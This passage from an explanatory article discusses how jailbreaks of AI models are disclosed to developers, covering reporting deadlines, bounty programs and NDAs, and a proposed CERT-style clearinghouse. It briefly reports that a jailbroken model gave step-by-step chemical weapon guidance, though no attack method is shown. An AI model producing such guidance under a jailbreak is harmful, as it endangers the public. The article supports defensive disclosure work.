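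Some incidents also have legal reporting deadlines. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU Code calls for a first report within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

### When an outsider finds the jailbreak

Developers can only respond to attacks they know about, and outsiders find many of them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, describe how hard it can be to report an attack. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI's address for reporting problems with its models, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

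As of August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a specific route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI either had no vulnerability program or excluded jailbreaks from it. Google directs people to the feedback buttons in its products, which let a user flag a bad answer but not describe the method that produced it. The company says fixing these problems takes long-term work across several disciplines, so a disclosure program is the wrong tool. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defenses can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples.

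OpenAI and Anthropic offer rewards for finding weapons-related jailbreaks, but participants must sign a nondisclosure agreement. Under Anthropic's agreement, they need the company's consent to disclose even flaws it has already fixed. It is unclear whether a researcher who finds an attack that works on several companies' models may warn the other companies. Someone who refuses to sign has no safe way to report the attack, and publishing it would let criminals use it before anyone could block it.

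Developers also decide for themselves how severe a reported flaw is, often using rubrics that researchers can't see. They have a reason to understate the severity, because a universal jailbreak is embarrassing. They may even have a reason not to reply, since a record of the warning could help someone sue them later.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to make four changes immediately:

- Limit nondisclosure agreements to the prompts and harmful answers, so that researchers can describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and can warn governments and other affected developers.
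- Publish the rubric for severity, ideally with an independent expert to hear appeals.
- Accept reports all year and across many kinds of harm.
- Share jailbreak data and defenses with other developers routinely.

Anthropic's newer program for Claude Fable 5, which covers cyberattacks, is open to anyone and requires no nondisclosure agreement. Researchers can publish their findings once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic, and they can share them with other companies. The program doesn't pay researchers or cover biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic also worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks.

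For the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse for jailbreak reports. It would check who submitted each report, grade them all on the same scale, and notify all the affected developers and governments at once. Developers would have a limited time to fix a jailbreak before the researcher could publish. The clearinghouse would pay rewards from a fund supplied by the developers, and publish how many jailbreaks each model had and how long they took to fix. The proposal is based on the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled software flaws in a similar way since 1988.

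Gleave runs FAR.AI, which finds jailbreaks and reports them to developers, so he has an interest in how they treat such reports. But his argument is convincing, particularly for attacks that work on several companies' models. The comparison with software is less exact for fixes, because close variants of a blocked jailbreak may still work. Publishing even a general description after a fix could therefore help attackers more than it would with ordinary software. A clearinghouse would also hold working attacks on every major model, making it an attractive target for thieves.

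A smaller version already exists. In July 2026, researchers from six US universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the CERT center's existing process. Developers don't have to respond to the reports.
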